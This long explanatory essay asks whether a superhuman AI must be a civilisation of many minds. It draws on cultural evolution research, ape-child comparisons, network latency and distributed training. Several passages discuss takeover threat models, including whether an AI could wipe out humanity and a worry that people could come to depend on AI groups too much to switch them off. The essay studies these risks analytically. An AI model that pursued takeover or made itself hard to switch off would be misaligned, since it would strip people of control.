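# Whether an AI that outperforms humanity must be a civilisation of many minds

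## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind whose abilities far exceed those of human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. This definition compares it with individuals, but humanity can do many things that no individual can, such as build an airliner starting from ore and oil. Some writers therefore make the civilisation claim, which is that an AI able to outperform humanity would have to work as a society of cooperating and competing minds. On the opposing single-agent view, one model with one set of goals could outperform humanity, whether it ran once or as many copies. The disagreement matters for forecasts of catastrophe because many of them involve a single system pursuing a single goal.

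Both positions rely on a few engineering terms. A model is a trained AI system. Its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, determine how it responds to an input. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own memory of the task at hand. Two people who question the same chatbot at once are usually talking to two instances of one model. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. Agents can be quite narrow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) gave the leading chess programs as examples of machines that pursue goals without being conscious. A multi-agent system consists of several instances or models that divide a task and exchange messages. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of its members.

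### An early version of the claim

The civilisation claim appears early in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The researcher Kaj Sotala had asked readers for arguments that AIs would always need something from people and would therefore keep them alive. He was gathering material for the survey that became Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) His own short list of arguments included Samuel Butler's 1863 idea that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

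The thread probably dates from 2012. One commenter replied with a design for an AGI built as a network of machines of equal standing, or nodes, which would follow general rules that let them think together. Such an AI would be "more similar to mankind than to a man", because slow links would connect fast processors, much as slow speech connects quick brains. People could join the network as extra nodes, though they would be slower. The rules would guard against breakdowns in cooperation, from nodes wasting effort on elaborate models of one another to outright war, and would protect the human nodes too. The commenter justified the design on engineering grounds, not as kindness. A node that works out in advance what its neighbours will conclude repeats their computation, so an efficient node trusts them and does not try to calculate every consequence of its acts.

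Another participant objected that the machines in this story do not need people, but keep them as a by-product of rules that exist for other reasons. The commenter answered that humans are nodes and that the network needs its nodes. That answer looks weak because a network can usually keep working without its slowest members. A rule that admits very slow nodes would therefore need further justification. But the objection concerns only human survival, and does not challenge the picture of a large AI as a kind of society.

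The other half of the commenter's case concerned goals. People who worry about AI often assume it will have a utility function, a rule that ranks possible outcomes by giving each one a number. If a program searches for the microchip design settings that give the best performance, it can compute a score for each candidate from the design itself, and the goal is easy to write down. If a machine's goal is instead for a better chip to exist in the physical world, the score depends on matter outside the computer. To pursue that goal, the machine needs a world model, the part of a system that predicts how the world will respond to its actions, and a way to pick out the chip within that model. The stock example of a dangerous AI, one that fills the universe with paperclips, has a physical goal like this. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify such a goal at all, and added that useful AI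 does not require one.

### The argument as five premises

The commenter never set the argument out step by step. The list below is a reconstruction, and it fills gaps with claims from other writers. The full case seems to need five premises:

1. Humanity's ability to reshape the world belongs to the group.
2. A large enough intelligence has to split into separate nodes, because information moves too slowly between its distant parts.
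3. Nodes that differ from one another find solutions that one mind would miss.
4. The nodes have to compete as well as cooperate.
5. An AI can pursue a dangerous goal only if it can score that goal against a detailed model of the world.

The comment contains the point about splitting almost word for word, and the point about goals only a little less directly. It implies, through the comparison with mankind, that ability belongs to the group, and other writers have made this explicit. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) sets out Magnus Vinding's argument that a hunter-gatherer could draw only on the resources of a tribe, while a modern person draws on a global network. If so, the moment when an AI matches one person matters less than people tend to think, since one person's intelligence does not achieve much, and AIs would need the capability of human society before they could wipe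 out humanity.

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, emphasised brains instead. He wrote that human brains made complex social organisation possible, that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect, and that brain power is arguably what limits the pace of civilisation. As statements of fact, the two positions are compatible, since civilisation could need good brains while brains need civilisation. They differ on whether a more capable AI would have to reproduce the society or only the kind of brain that can build and use one.

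Diversity and competition have the least support in the comment. All of its nodes follow the same protocol, and warfare between them counts as a failure. A better source for competition is the "World-Wide-Mind" proposed by the computer scientist Mark Humphrys, a single mind whose parts run on many servers around the world. Humphrys expected researchers to disagree about how to divide up the work, so the parts would overlap and conflict. In the simplest version of his scheme, the parts settle their competition by exchanging numeric weights over low-bandwidth links. But his motive was practical, as he thought building AI might be too big a job for any one laboratory. That is a reason a mind might have competing parts, but it falls well short of showing that a capable mind must have them.

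The commenter offered the network as one possible scenario and added a general remark about hardware. Under the stronger civilisation claim, an AI that outperforms humanity must be a civilisation of many minds. This rules out every other design, so one working counterexample would refute it. Nobody can point to an AI of either design that outperforms humanity, so the case for the claim rests on its premises.

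In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Ben Goertzel, an advocate of networked AI, asked how to stop someone from cloning a small portion of a decentralised intelligence and turning it into a harmful AGI. He thinks cryptographic methods can help, including ones that let several parties compute jointly without revealing their data to one another. But the problem only arises if a fragment can work without the rest, and such a fragment would not need the whole society to be dangerous.

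The premise about goals is also logically separate from the other four. Someone could accept that a powerful AI would have to be a society and still fear it, given what human societies have done to one another. Someone else could think a lone agent capable of outperforming humanity but doubt that anyone could give it a goal about the physical world. The commenter held both that a powerful AI must be a society and that it couldn't be given such a goal, which makes the conclusion sound more reassuring than either view does alone.

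### Three ways to surpass human minds

A society is only one form that greater intelligence could take. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three, and *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the chapter on them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A model that matched a good engineer and ran a thousand times as fast would do a year of the engineer's work in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Companies, governments and academic fields are collective intelligences, and a research community thousands of times larger than today's and better run might be a collective superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, such as following a proof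 too intricate for any human. Bostrom compares the difference between this last form and humans to the difference between humans and other animals.

That analogy is disputed. According to Sotala, Vinding holds that humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations are largely indistinguishable from chimpanzees. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a milder version of the point in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He wrote that individual humans are generally intelligent, but that what mattered for the chimpanzees was the cultural evolution of millions of humans together. If most of the gap between the species comes from culture, the standard illustration of quality superintelligence largely illustrates collective intelligence.

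Speed and numbers can also have different effects. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups need work that can be divided, spend effort on communication, and have no member as fast as a comparable speed intelligence. The post infers that a fast enough single mind could do at least as well as a group on anything. It considers one exception, that groups bring together people with varied knowledge and approaches, but sets it aside because a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. This assumes that one system can vary its approach as widely as a group of different people does, which a defender of the diversity premise would deny.

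Bostrom distinguished between the direct reach of each form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach, meaning the tasks it could do after first building another form. He thought all three forms had the same indirect reach, because a single brilliant mind could set up a vast organisation and a vast organisation could design a brilliant mind. The civilisation claim therefore adds something to Bostrom's framework only if it is about direct reach, and means that an AI is already working as a society at the moment when it outperforms humanity.

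### What counts as a civilisation

The phrase "is a civilisation" has at least three readings. One concerns how the AI got its knowledge. Today's language models learned from text that a very large number of people wrote over centuries, so in this sense each model is the product of a civilisation. That doesn't mean the trained model has to be a society, just as a student who learns from a library is still one student.

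On another reading, the society is inside the model. Its internal parts might act as separate minds that argue, specialise and check one another, even though only one instance is running. *Exploitation and cooperation in ecology, government, business, and AI*, an essay posted to the same community of forums, reasonably observes that any artificial intelligence will have internal structure. But internal structure isn't enough to make something a society, since even a pocket calculator has it. For the civilisation claim to have content on this reading, the parts would need to be independent enough that words like "cooperate" and "compete" help explain how the model behaves.

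On the plainest reading, the claim is about how many agents are running and whether they exchange messages. Ngo expected that developers who had trained even a single AGI would copy it many times to get more work out of it, and would connect the copies so that they could share what they learned. He called the result a collective AGI. Its members may be hard to count because, as the essay on exploitation and cooperation points out, artificial intelligences do not come in standard-sized units the way people do. Location does not settle the number either. Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to assume that early AIs would be in one place, and Humphrys wanted one mind spread over the whole internet.

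These readings can give opposite answers about the same machine. One instance of a language model, running alone, is the product of a civilisation on the first reading and a single agent on the last. Experiments on its internals would have to test whether it contains a society.

### What counts as outperforming humanity

"Outperforms humanity" is just as loose and could mean any of three standards. The weakest is to outperform any individual person, which is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition. A harder one is to outperform the best organisation in a field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes groups and institutions as intelligences that routinely outperform individual humans, so an AI could surpass every chemist and still be outperformed by a chemical company. The hardest is to outperform everyone together. In Bostrom's sketch of how machine intelligence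 might grow, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises, an AI first reaches the human level, then a crossover point at which most of the inputs to its further growth come from the AI itself, and only after that matches the capability of all of human civilisation.

A participant in the LessWrong thread illustrated the gap between these standards by comparing an AI with one person's abilities to one more person in a world that then held 7 billion, which might be a historic event but not an apocalypse. "Everyone together" is also ambiguous. It could mean humanity at its best, with everyone coordinated and using humanity's own AI tools, or humanity as it normally behaves. *Superintelligence 5* notes that organisations tend to be slower than their members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the employee who responds is no quicker for working for a large retailer, and any intelligence the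 company contributes went into procedures it wrote months or years before. It would be much easier for an AI to outpace humanity as it normally behaves than humanity at its best.

### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies of one model to design a new microchip. This is a society of a thousand if we count running agents, but it hardly qualifies as a society under the premises about diversity and competition, because the copies share their parameters and work towards one goal. Bostrom listed duplication among the advantages of digital minds partly because copies could have well-aligned goals. The copies' memories will diverge as they work on different parts of the chip, which may produce some useful variety, but it is not obvious that they will differ in the way a physicist differs from an accountant. Supporters of the single-agent view count such a team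 as a single agent because it consists of copies of one model with one set of goals. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps would disappear if they agreed on how to classify this case.

Whether the project needs the thousand copies depends on what they have to beat. A single instance might be enough to outdo any one engineer. More copies would probably help to outdo the best chip company, since a company does many things at once, but the gain depends on how much of the work the copies can do side by side. Suppose the project would take one instance 1,000 days and a tenth of the work has to happen in strict order. A thousand copies would finish the other 900 days of work in 0.9 days, but the ordered part would still take 100 days, for a total of about 101, not counting time spent on messages. One instance that ran a thousand times faster would finish everything in a single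 day. Both routes do the same amount of work, so they need roughly the same compute budget, which is the total computation allowed for a task. Developers often count it in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In this example the fast instance finishes about 100 times sooner, but the premise about splitting assumes that past some size nobody can build one.

To outdo everyone together, the copies would need more than a good design. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* treated self-sufficiency as a requirement for AIs to drive humanity extinct, and described some of the work involved: mining quartz, turning it into sheets of silicon, and etching the sheets into chips. The contributor also asked how many people it would take to sustain a given population of AIs. A thousand copies better than every chip designer on Earth would still depend, at least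 for a while, on people to mine the quartz.

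## How much of human ability belongs to the group

The first premise is that humanity's ability to reshape the world belongs to the group. For example, the people who mine quartz, slice silicon and design processors each know only part of how to make a chip, and hardly any of them worked out their own part from scratch. The usual explanation is cumulative culture. People copy existing solutions, a few find improvements, and the next generation copies the improved versions. Eventually, the group has techniques that no member could have discovered in a lifetime. *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture* notes that no individual can now produce or handle the whole tool kit of a state society.

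The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case for a wide audience in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). *Limits to Learning*, a LessWrong post that builds on the book, gives examples. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they did not know, as the Inuit did, how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make warm clothes. Europeans also used Roman numerals, which made arithmetic cumbersome, for over a thousand years, and learned the better system through translations of Arabic texts. No Roman invented a zero, though a Roman child could presumably have learned to use one.

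According to the post, culture also changed human bodies. Cooking allowed smaller teeth and shorter guts, and the visible whites of human eyes help a beginner see what an expert is looking at. On this account, people are born ready to absorb culture, and that readiness belongs to each person's brain.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has not changed much over time, so techne probably accounts for most of the growth in human power. This does not settle how much of the original gap between humans and other apes was a gap in intelligence.

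### Children and apes

Comparing toddlers with apes is one way to test this. If culture makes most of the difference, toddlers, who have not yet absorbed much of it, should reason about objects roughly as well as apes do and be ahead mainly in learning from others. If human brains are better for every purpose, toddlers should be ahead on every kind of task.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, ran this comparison on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person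 was trying to do. These are some of the scores:

| Trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Choosing a suitable tool | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees scored about the same overall on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored about twice as high as the chimpanzees or the orangutans. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural explanation.

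De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected in a letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, that humans had run every test, so only the apes had to read social cues from another species. They added that the children had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the parent and the instructions should have helped on the physical tasks too. The children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes, and the one study that had compared human with ape demonstrators found no difference. They could also cite a survey in which Boesch, one of their critics, had concluded that human experimenters did not seem to explain why humans do better.

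Their reply also clarified the most lopsided result by noting that children tend to copy the exact method they have seen, while apes often prefer to solve the problem their own way. So the 10% score doesn't show that chimpanzees can't learn from others. The difference still matters for culture, because a group that rarely copies faithfully will have trouble accumulating anything.

Children and chimpanzees tied on average in the physical tasks, but children did better on all three that required a judgement about cause and effect before acting, such as using a noise to infer where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues allowed that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds. That would be much closer to general intelligence. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so their tie with toddlers is little evidence of what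 an untaught human adult could do.

Even on the reading most favourable to the group, the experiment places some ability in the individual. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up in close contact with humans, yet they did not take up human culture as a child does. The children's capacity to absorb that culture was therefore in their own minds.

### The lost tools of Tasmania

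If culture accumulates because many people contribute to it, a group that shrinks should lose some of what it knows. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia. Its people later stopped making bone tools and some others. In 2004 Henrich used a mathematical model to attribute the loss to the island's small population. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* explains that copying is inaccurate, so technology decays once a population falls below a critical size.

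The mechanism needs only a little algebra. Suppose that everyone in a generation copies the best toolmaker. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and a lucky or gifted learner occasionally does better than the teacher. With N learners, and with the variation following a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail), the best skill in the group changes each generation by

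$$-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

on average. If the typical loss is eight times the variation, the group needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill. If the loss is nine times the variation, it needs about 4,500. Below the threshold, each generation's best toolmaker is usually a little worse than the last.

Critics have attacked both the assumptions and the history. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* relays the objection that the result may depend on the lopsided distribution, and on learners strongly favouring the most skilled teachers instead of copying at random. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population mattered much less when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition of complexity instead. By contrast, in the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, where separate populations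 meet and combine their inventions, small changes in population have disproportionate effects on the number of cultural traits.

The Tasmanian record seems to fit the model poorly. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that it conflicts with the demographic models' predictions. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review reporting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but also made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. The anthropologist Dwight Read had pointed to small populations elsewhere that maintained highly complex technologies, though *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that Henrich published a response.

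Comparisons between living or recent societies have given mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex tool kits. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a tally in which more than two-thirds of the tests to date did not support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool-kit complexity better than population density did.

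*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a laboratory experiment that found the opposite of what the model implies. Participants made paper planes over successive "generations". When they could learn from one predecessor, the planes flew further over time, but when they could learn from two or four, the planes did not improve. The larger groups had produced more variety and better planes to copy, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the extra examples overloaded participants' working memory. The experiment may be a weak test of culture, because paper planes are much simpler than canoes and people working alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor. It still shows that adding people need not help if they cannot use what the others know.

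The critics dispute whether the number of people sets the level of technology. They can still accept that people build on one another's work. The dispute matters for the civilisation claim because a strong and reliable population effect would have suggested a minimum number of minds for a given level of ability, but the evidence does not establish such a minimum.

### Why geniuses do not take over the world

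Vinding's argument that an AI would have to match human society before it could destroy humanity draws on this view. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and says that neither rules much of the Earth. He thinks humans stand apart because they have a greater capacity to accumulate information, especially through language, but that this capacity is almost useless until millions of people cooperate. He adds that the easiest way for an AI to gain a society's capabilities would be to work with people peacefully.

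But millions of chimpanzees would not build a civilisation either. Vinding explains this by saying that humans accumulate information better, which is a fact about each human's brain. Human power depends on both the brain and the group, somewhat as the area of a field depends on both length and width, so the question of what share belongs to the group may have no good answer. It makes more sense to ask what would happen if one factor changed a great deal while the other stayed fixed. The thirty-against-thirty comparison does not address that, because it holds both human factors at a low level.

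François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, put the case more strongly in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass humans. Chollet argued that a clever person who grows up in the jungle never becomes more than a clever ape, and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional control over the world. He thought that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI over a very long time, and that this AI could no more create something greater than itself than any one person can.

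Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compared children who grow up without human company to the visual cortex, which also develops badly without light. Evolution tends to rely on anything the environment always provides, and human children have always had other humans around. The fate of feral children therefore shows that human brains need culture to develop, but it is little evidence about whether an engineer could build a mind that did not.

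His reply about geniuses is probably the more important one. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and all humans have nearly the same brain design. We therefore cannot infer from the narrow range of human ability what lies outside it. By Chollet's reasoning, we could conclude that humans cannot reach the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees have not built rockets.

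Yudkowsky also thought Chollet's argument needed a general rule that no single agency can get much further on a problem than civilisation has got with a lot of effort. Chess programs had already broken that rule, as had Go programs that learned without records of human games. He cited a 1999 game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. The game shows that one mind can beat a badly connected crowd, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of chess players.

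The chess and Go programs refute the general rule, so Chollet's side needs a reason why most real problems differ from chess and Go. Yudkowsky asked for one, and *Limits to Learning* later proposed one.

### Data as the limit

The limit on learning may be data. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a language model's performance, its size and the amount of data it learns from. *Limits to Learning* treats size as roughly how much a model thinks and data as how much it has observed. A Go program can generate practically unlimited data by playing itself, but data about the physical world is slow to collect, and beyond some point further thinking about the same observations yields little.

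The post infers from this that no individual AI could take over the world at the first attempt. Nobody has done anything like it, so the AI would have nothing to imitate and would have to learn from failures, which people would notice. The post does regard groups of AIs as dangerous, because if they ran part of the economy by themselves, they could develop their own culture, and humans might come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

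Some of the post's supporting claims go too far. It puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none", and suggests that a cat's brain could do the work of GPT-4 if someone could set its synapses directly, but nobody has shown either. One commenter objected that intelligence includes how fast a mind learns, and that some people are much better than others at reusing what they copy. The post's answer is that extra ability brings diminishing returns compared with extra data. This is plausible for language models, but diminishing returns can still add up to a large advantage if the ability grows far enough.

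A deeper problem with the data argument is that needing a lot of data does not by itself mean needing many minds. Humans have to gather experience in groups because each person has one body and one lifetime, and can pass on only part of what they learn. A single model could learn from the reports of thousands of robots or laboratories, though it would need many hands and sensors, and perhaps many years, to gather the data.

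### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that each previous leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Their evidence is historical, apart from debate-like reasoning inside today's models. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any participant could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the accounts' role in the wider economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue this series as a growing society of people and agents, and think the idea of a single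 giant mind is almost certainly wrong.

The earliest item in the series fits their claim badly, because group size and brain size seem to have grown together. Herrmann and colleagues mention that primates in larger groups also tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples because people adopted them without any comparable change in their brains. But these people could not enlarge their brains, so they could only improve their organisation. This pattern is weak evidence about AI developers, who can improve the organisation of their systems and also build a bigger or better model.

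### What a model inherits

Evans and colleagues describe language models as the cultural ratchet "made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the way knowledge accumulates without slipping back, and they say each parameter of a model holds a compressed trace of human communication. This describes the source of a model's abilities well, but it also weakens the case that a powerful AI must be a society. If training can pack much of what civilisation has written into one set of parameters, the model has that knowledge without repeating the social process that produced it.

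In a comment on Sotala's post, the AI alignment researcher Vadim Kosoy argued that an AGI would not start from scratch, because it would have humanity's accumulated knowledge at its disposal. He added that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its membership, because communication and coordination take time and effort, so it would not be very surprising if one AGI turned out more intelligent than humanity as a whole. That last step is speculative, as Kosoy acknowledged the whole discussion was, and nobody knows how the intelligence of a single system scales.

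Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, whereas a teacher cannot pass a skill to a student intact. In the Tasmanian model, exact copying reduces the loss α to zero and the population threshold to less than one learner, so a society of machines would not need thousands of members just to preserve its knowledge.

Large numbers would still help with discovery. By the same formula, a million learners would improve about 25 times as fast as one if nothing were lost in copying. But N in the formula counts attempts, so one learner trying a million times would do as well as a million learners trying once each. If the attempts had to happen at the same time, many copies of one model could make them. The formula would stop applying only if the copies all tended to make the same mistakes, because it assumes that their results vary independently.

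### What the records leave out

A model can inherit only what somebody recorded. Vinding stressed that most of what people do in the economy, from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading a face, is not written down. People carry this knowledge in their habits, their muscles and the way they work together, and he thought newcomers could acquire it only by trial and error.

Sotala found the argument compelling, but less so than it would have been a few years earlier. He wrote in 2017 that unwritten skill is largely pattern recognition, and that computers were already better than people at recognising faces. Google had used a system from its AI company DeepMind to make power use in its data centres 15% more efficient, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. This kind of learning needed a lot of data, and a rule of thumb was that human-level performance took at least 10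 million labelled examples. Sotala expected businesses to install more sensors and reorganise themselves to supply the data, and he assumed they would have several decades to do this before AGI arrived. If AGI comes sooner, more of the unwritten knowledge will still be in people's heads, and the AI will depend on people for longer. Depending on people for knowledge and labour would not make the AI itself a society.

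Some knowledge is missing from the records because nobody has it yet. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in The Technium, called the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress "thinkism". He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the literature and thinking about it. Researchers have to run experiments, which often contradict one another and require further experiments.

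Kelly is surely right that some experiments are unavoidable, but they need not be numerous or slow. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky warned against sliding from "some amount of experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down". He imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. AI experiments run on computers, so work that depends on cell cultures or factories would probably speed up less. A commenter on Sotala's post thought that slow manufacturing and transport would rule out a takeover within days, and might stretch the process over decades.

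A human civilisation also has to wait for its experiments. A five-year drug trial takes just as long for a million minds as for one. A civilisation's advantage is that it can run thousands of trials in different places at once. Whether one mind could direct them all depends partly on how quickly it can exchange information with each place.

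## Whether a large mind must split into many

The commenter compared a networked AGI to mankind because the links between its processors would be slow. If a mind is too big to fit in one place, its parts wait a long time for one another, so each has to decide things alone. The wait depends on a link's bandwidth, which is how much information it carries per second, and its latency, which is how long a message takes to arrive. A lorry full of hard drives, for example, has very high bandwidth, but its data takes a long time to arrive.

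### Speech and cables

People exchange information slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages they compared. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS, ten native speakers of each language read out 15 short texts, and the researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable counted for less if the one before it made it easy to guess. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information, so the two languages convey information at nearly the same rate.

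AI chips exchange data far faster than people can by speaking. NVIDIA sells racks (cabinets) of 72 Rubin chips and lists a bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second for each chip's links within the rack, though a preliminary NVIDIA specification gives 3.6. The lower figure is about 600 billion times the rate of speech. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes data centres in which chips exchange 800 gigabits a second between racks. The table shows roughly how long different links would take to send a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte (eight bits) per parameter.

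| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 39 bits a second | 6,500 years |
| A modest long-distance data link | 5 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| Chips in different racks | 800 gigabits a second | 10 seconds |
| Chips in the same rack | 3 terabytes a second | under a second |

So the comparison with humanity mostly fails on bandwidth. It partly holds inside the machine, where chips also move data faster internally than they exchange it with chips in other racks. A Rubin chip reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second but reaches the network outside its rack at only 0.45, about 40 times slower. Engineers already run single models across many chips at these rates, though, so the gap is evidently too small to force each chip to be a separate mind.

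The commenter's argument from latency is stronger. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so a question and its answer spend about two microseconds in the cable crossing a 200-metre data hall. Network switches add more delay. In June 2025, Microsoft measured typical round trips between its data centres at about 79 milliseconds from the eastern United States to southern England, and about 164 to eastern Japan. The Atlantic round trip therefore takes about 40,000 times as long as the cable delay in the hall. In that time, one Rubin chip could do nearly three quadrillion of the simple calculations that make up AI training.

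Human conversation, by contrast, is limited by how little people can say in a second. The delay hardly matters, because sound crosses a table in a few milliseconds.

Suppose a developer splits a language model between Virginia and London. The model produces each token by passing numbers through successive stages of calculation, called layers. If it has 100 layers and they alternate between the two sites, each token needs about 100 crossings and takes about four seconds. If the first 50 layers are in Virginia and the rest are in London, each token needs only one round trip, which takes 79 milliseconds. The second arrangement is slow but usable, and the model is exactly as unified as before. Each long-distance exchange adds delay, but a designer can often arrange the work so that it needs fewer of them.

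The penalty for distance grows with the speed of thought. For a mind a million times faster than a person, a 79-millisecond round trip would be equivalent to a 22-hour wait for a person. Such a mind would have good reason to stay compact or to let its distant parts work independently. Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck even within one site, and it put racks on two storeys to shorten the cables.

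Whether a mind needs to spread out depends on its size. NVIDIA's rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model about twenty times, although a running model also needs room for its working memory. Training requires much more hardware, and Microsoft reports that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Nobody knows how big a model that outperformed humanity would be, but running a single instance in one building is at least compatible with current hardware.

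### Training in separate places

Training is also the stage at which engineers have let a system divide because its parts are far apart. A model learns in many steps, each of which adjusts its parameters slightly. Normally all the chips work from the same version of the parameters and pool their adjustments after every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this problem developed at Google.

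In DiLoCo, the method they built on, each of M groups of chips has its own full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. These groups are the "learners". After a number of steps, each learner reports how far its parameters have moved, and the system averages the movements:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_m^{\text{before}} - \theta_m^{\text{after}}\right)$$

Here θ stands for a learner's parameters. A central program uses the average to update a shared version of the model, which it sends back to the learners. In the newer method, the program combines whatever has arrived instead of waiting for every learner. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and lets the others catch up later. It also handles only a twenty-fourth of the model at a time, which limits the size of each exchange.

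Douillard and colleagues tested this with simulated breakdowns. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. The conventional method spent 58% of its time on useful work, while eight separate learners spent 88%, and the resulting models scored about the same on language tests. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) announced a test over real distances, in which the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. That model is small compared with the trillions of parameters Microsoft mentions. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar method for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

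These results support part of the premise that a large mind must split into many. When links are slow and parts break down, it helps to let the parts work alone for a while, and the advantage grows with the size of the system. But the learners repeatedly merge into one model, which people cannot do with what they have learned, so they do not end up as a society. The evidence covers training only, and an agent that had to act in many distant places at once might not be able to wait for its parts to merge.

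### What division can and cannot speed up

Even with perfect links, the work that has to happen in order sets a limit, as it did for the thousand copies designing a microchip. Amdahl's law, which comes from a point the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967, gives the size of that limit. If a fraction s of the job has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

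$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are work that must be done in order. A thousand workers could do the other 95 hours of work in under six minutes, but they would still need the 5 hours, so they would finish the job only 19.6 times as fast as one worker. A hundred workers would finish it 16.8 times as fast, and no number of workers could finish it 20 times as fast.

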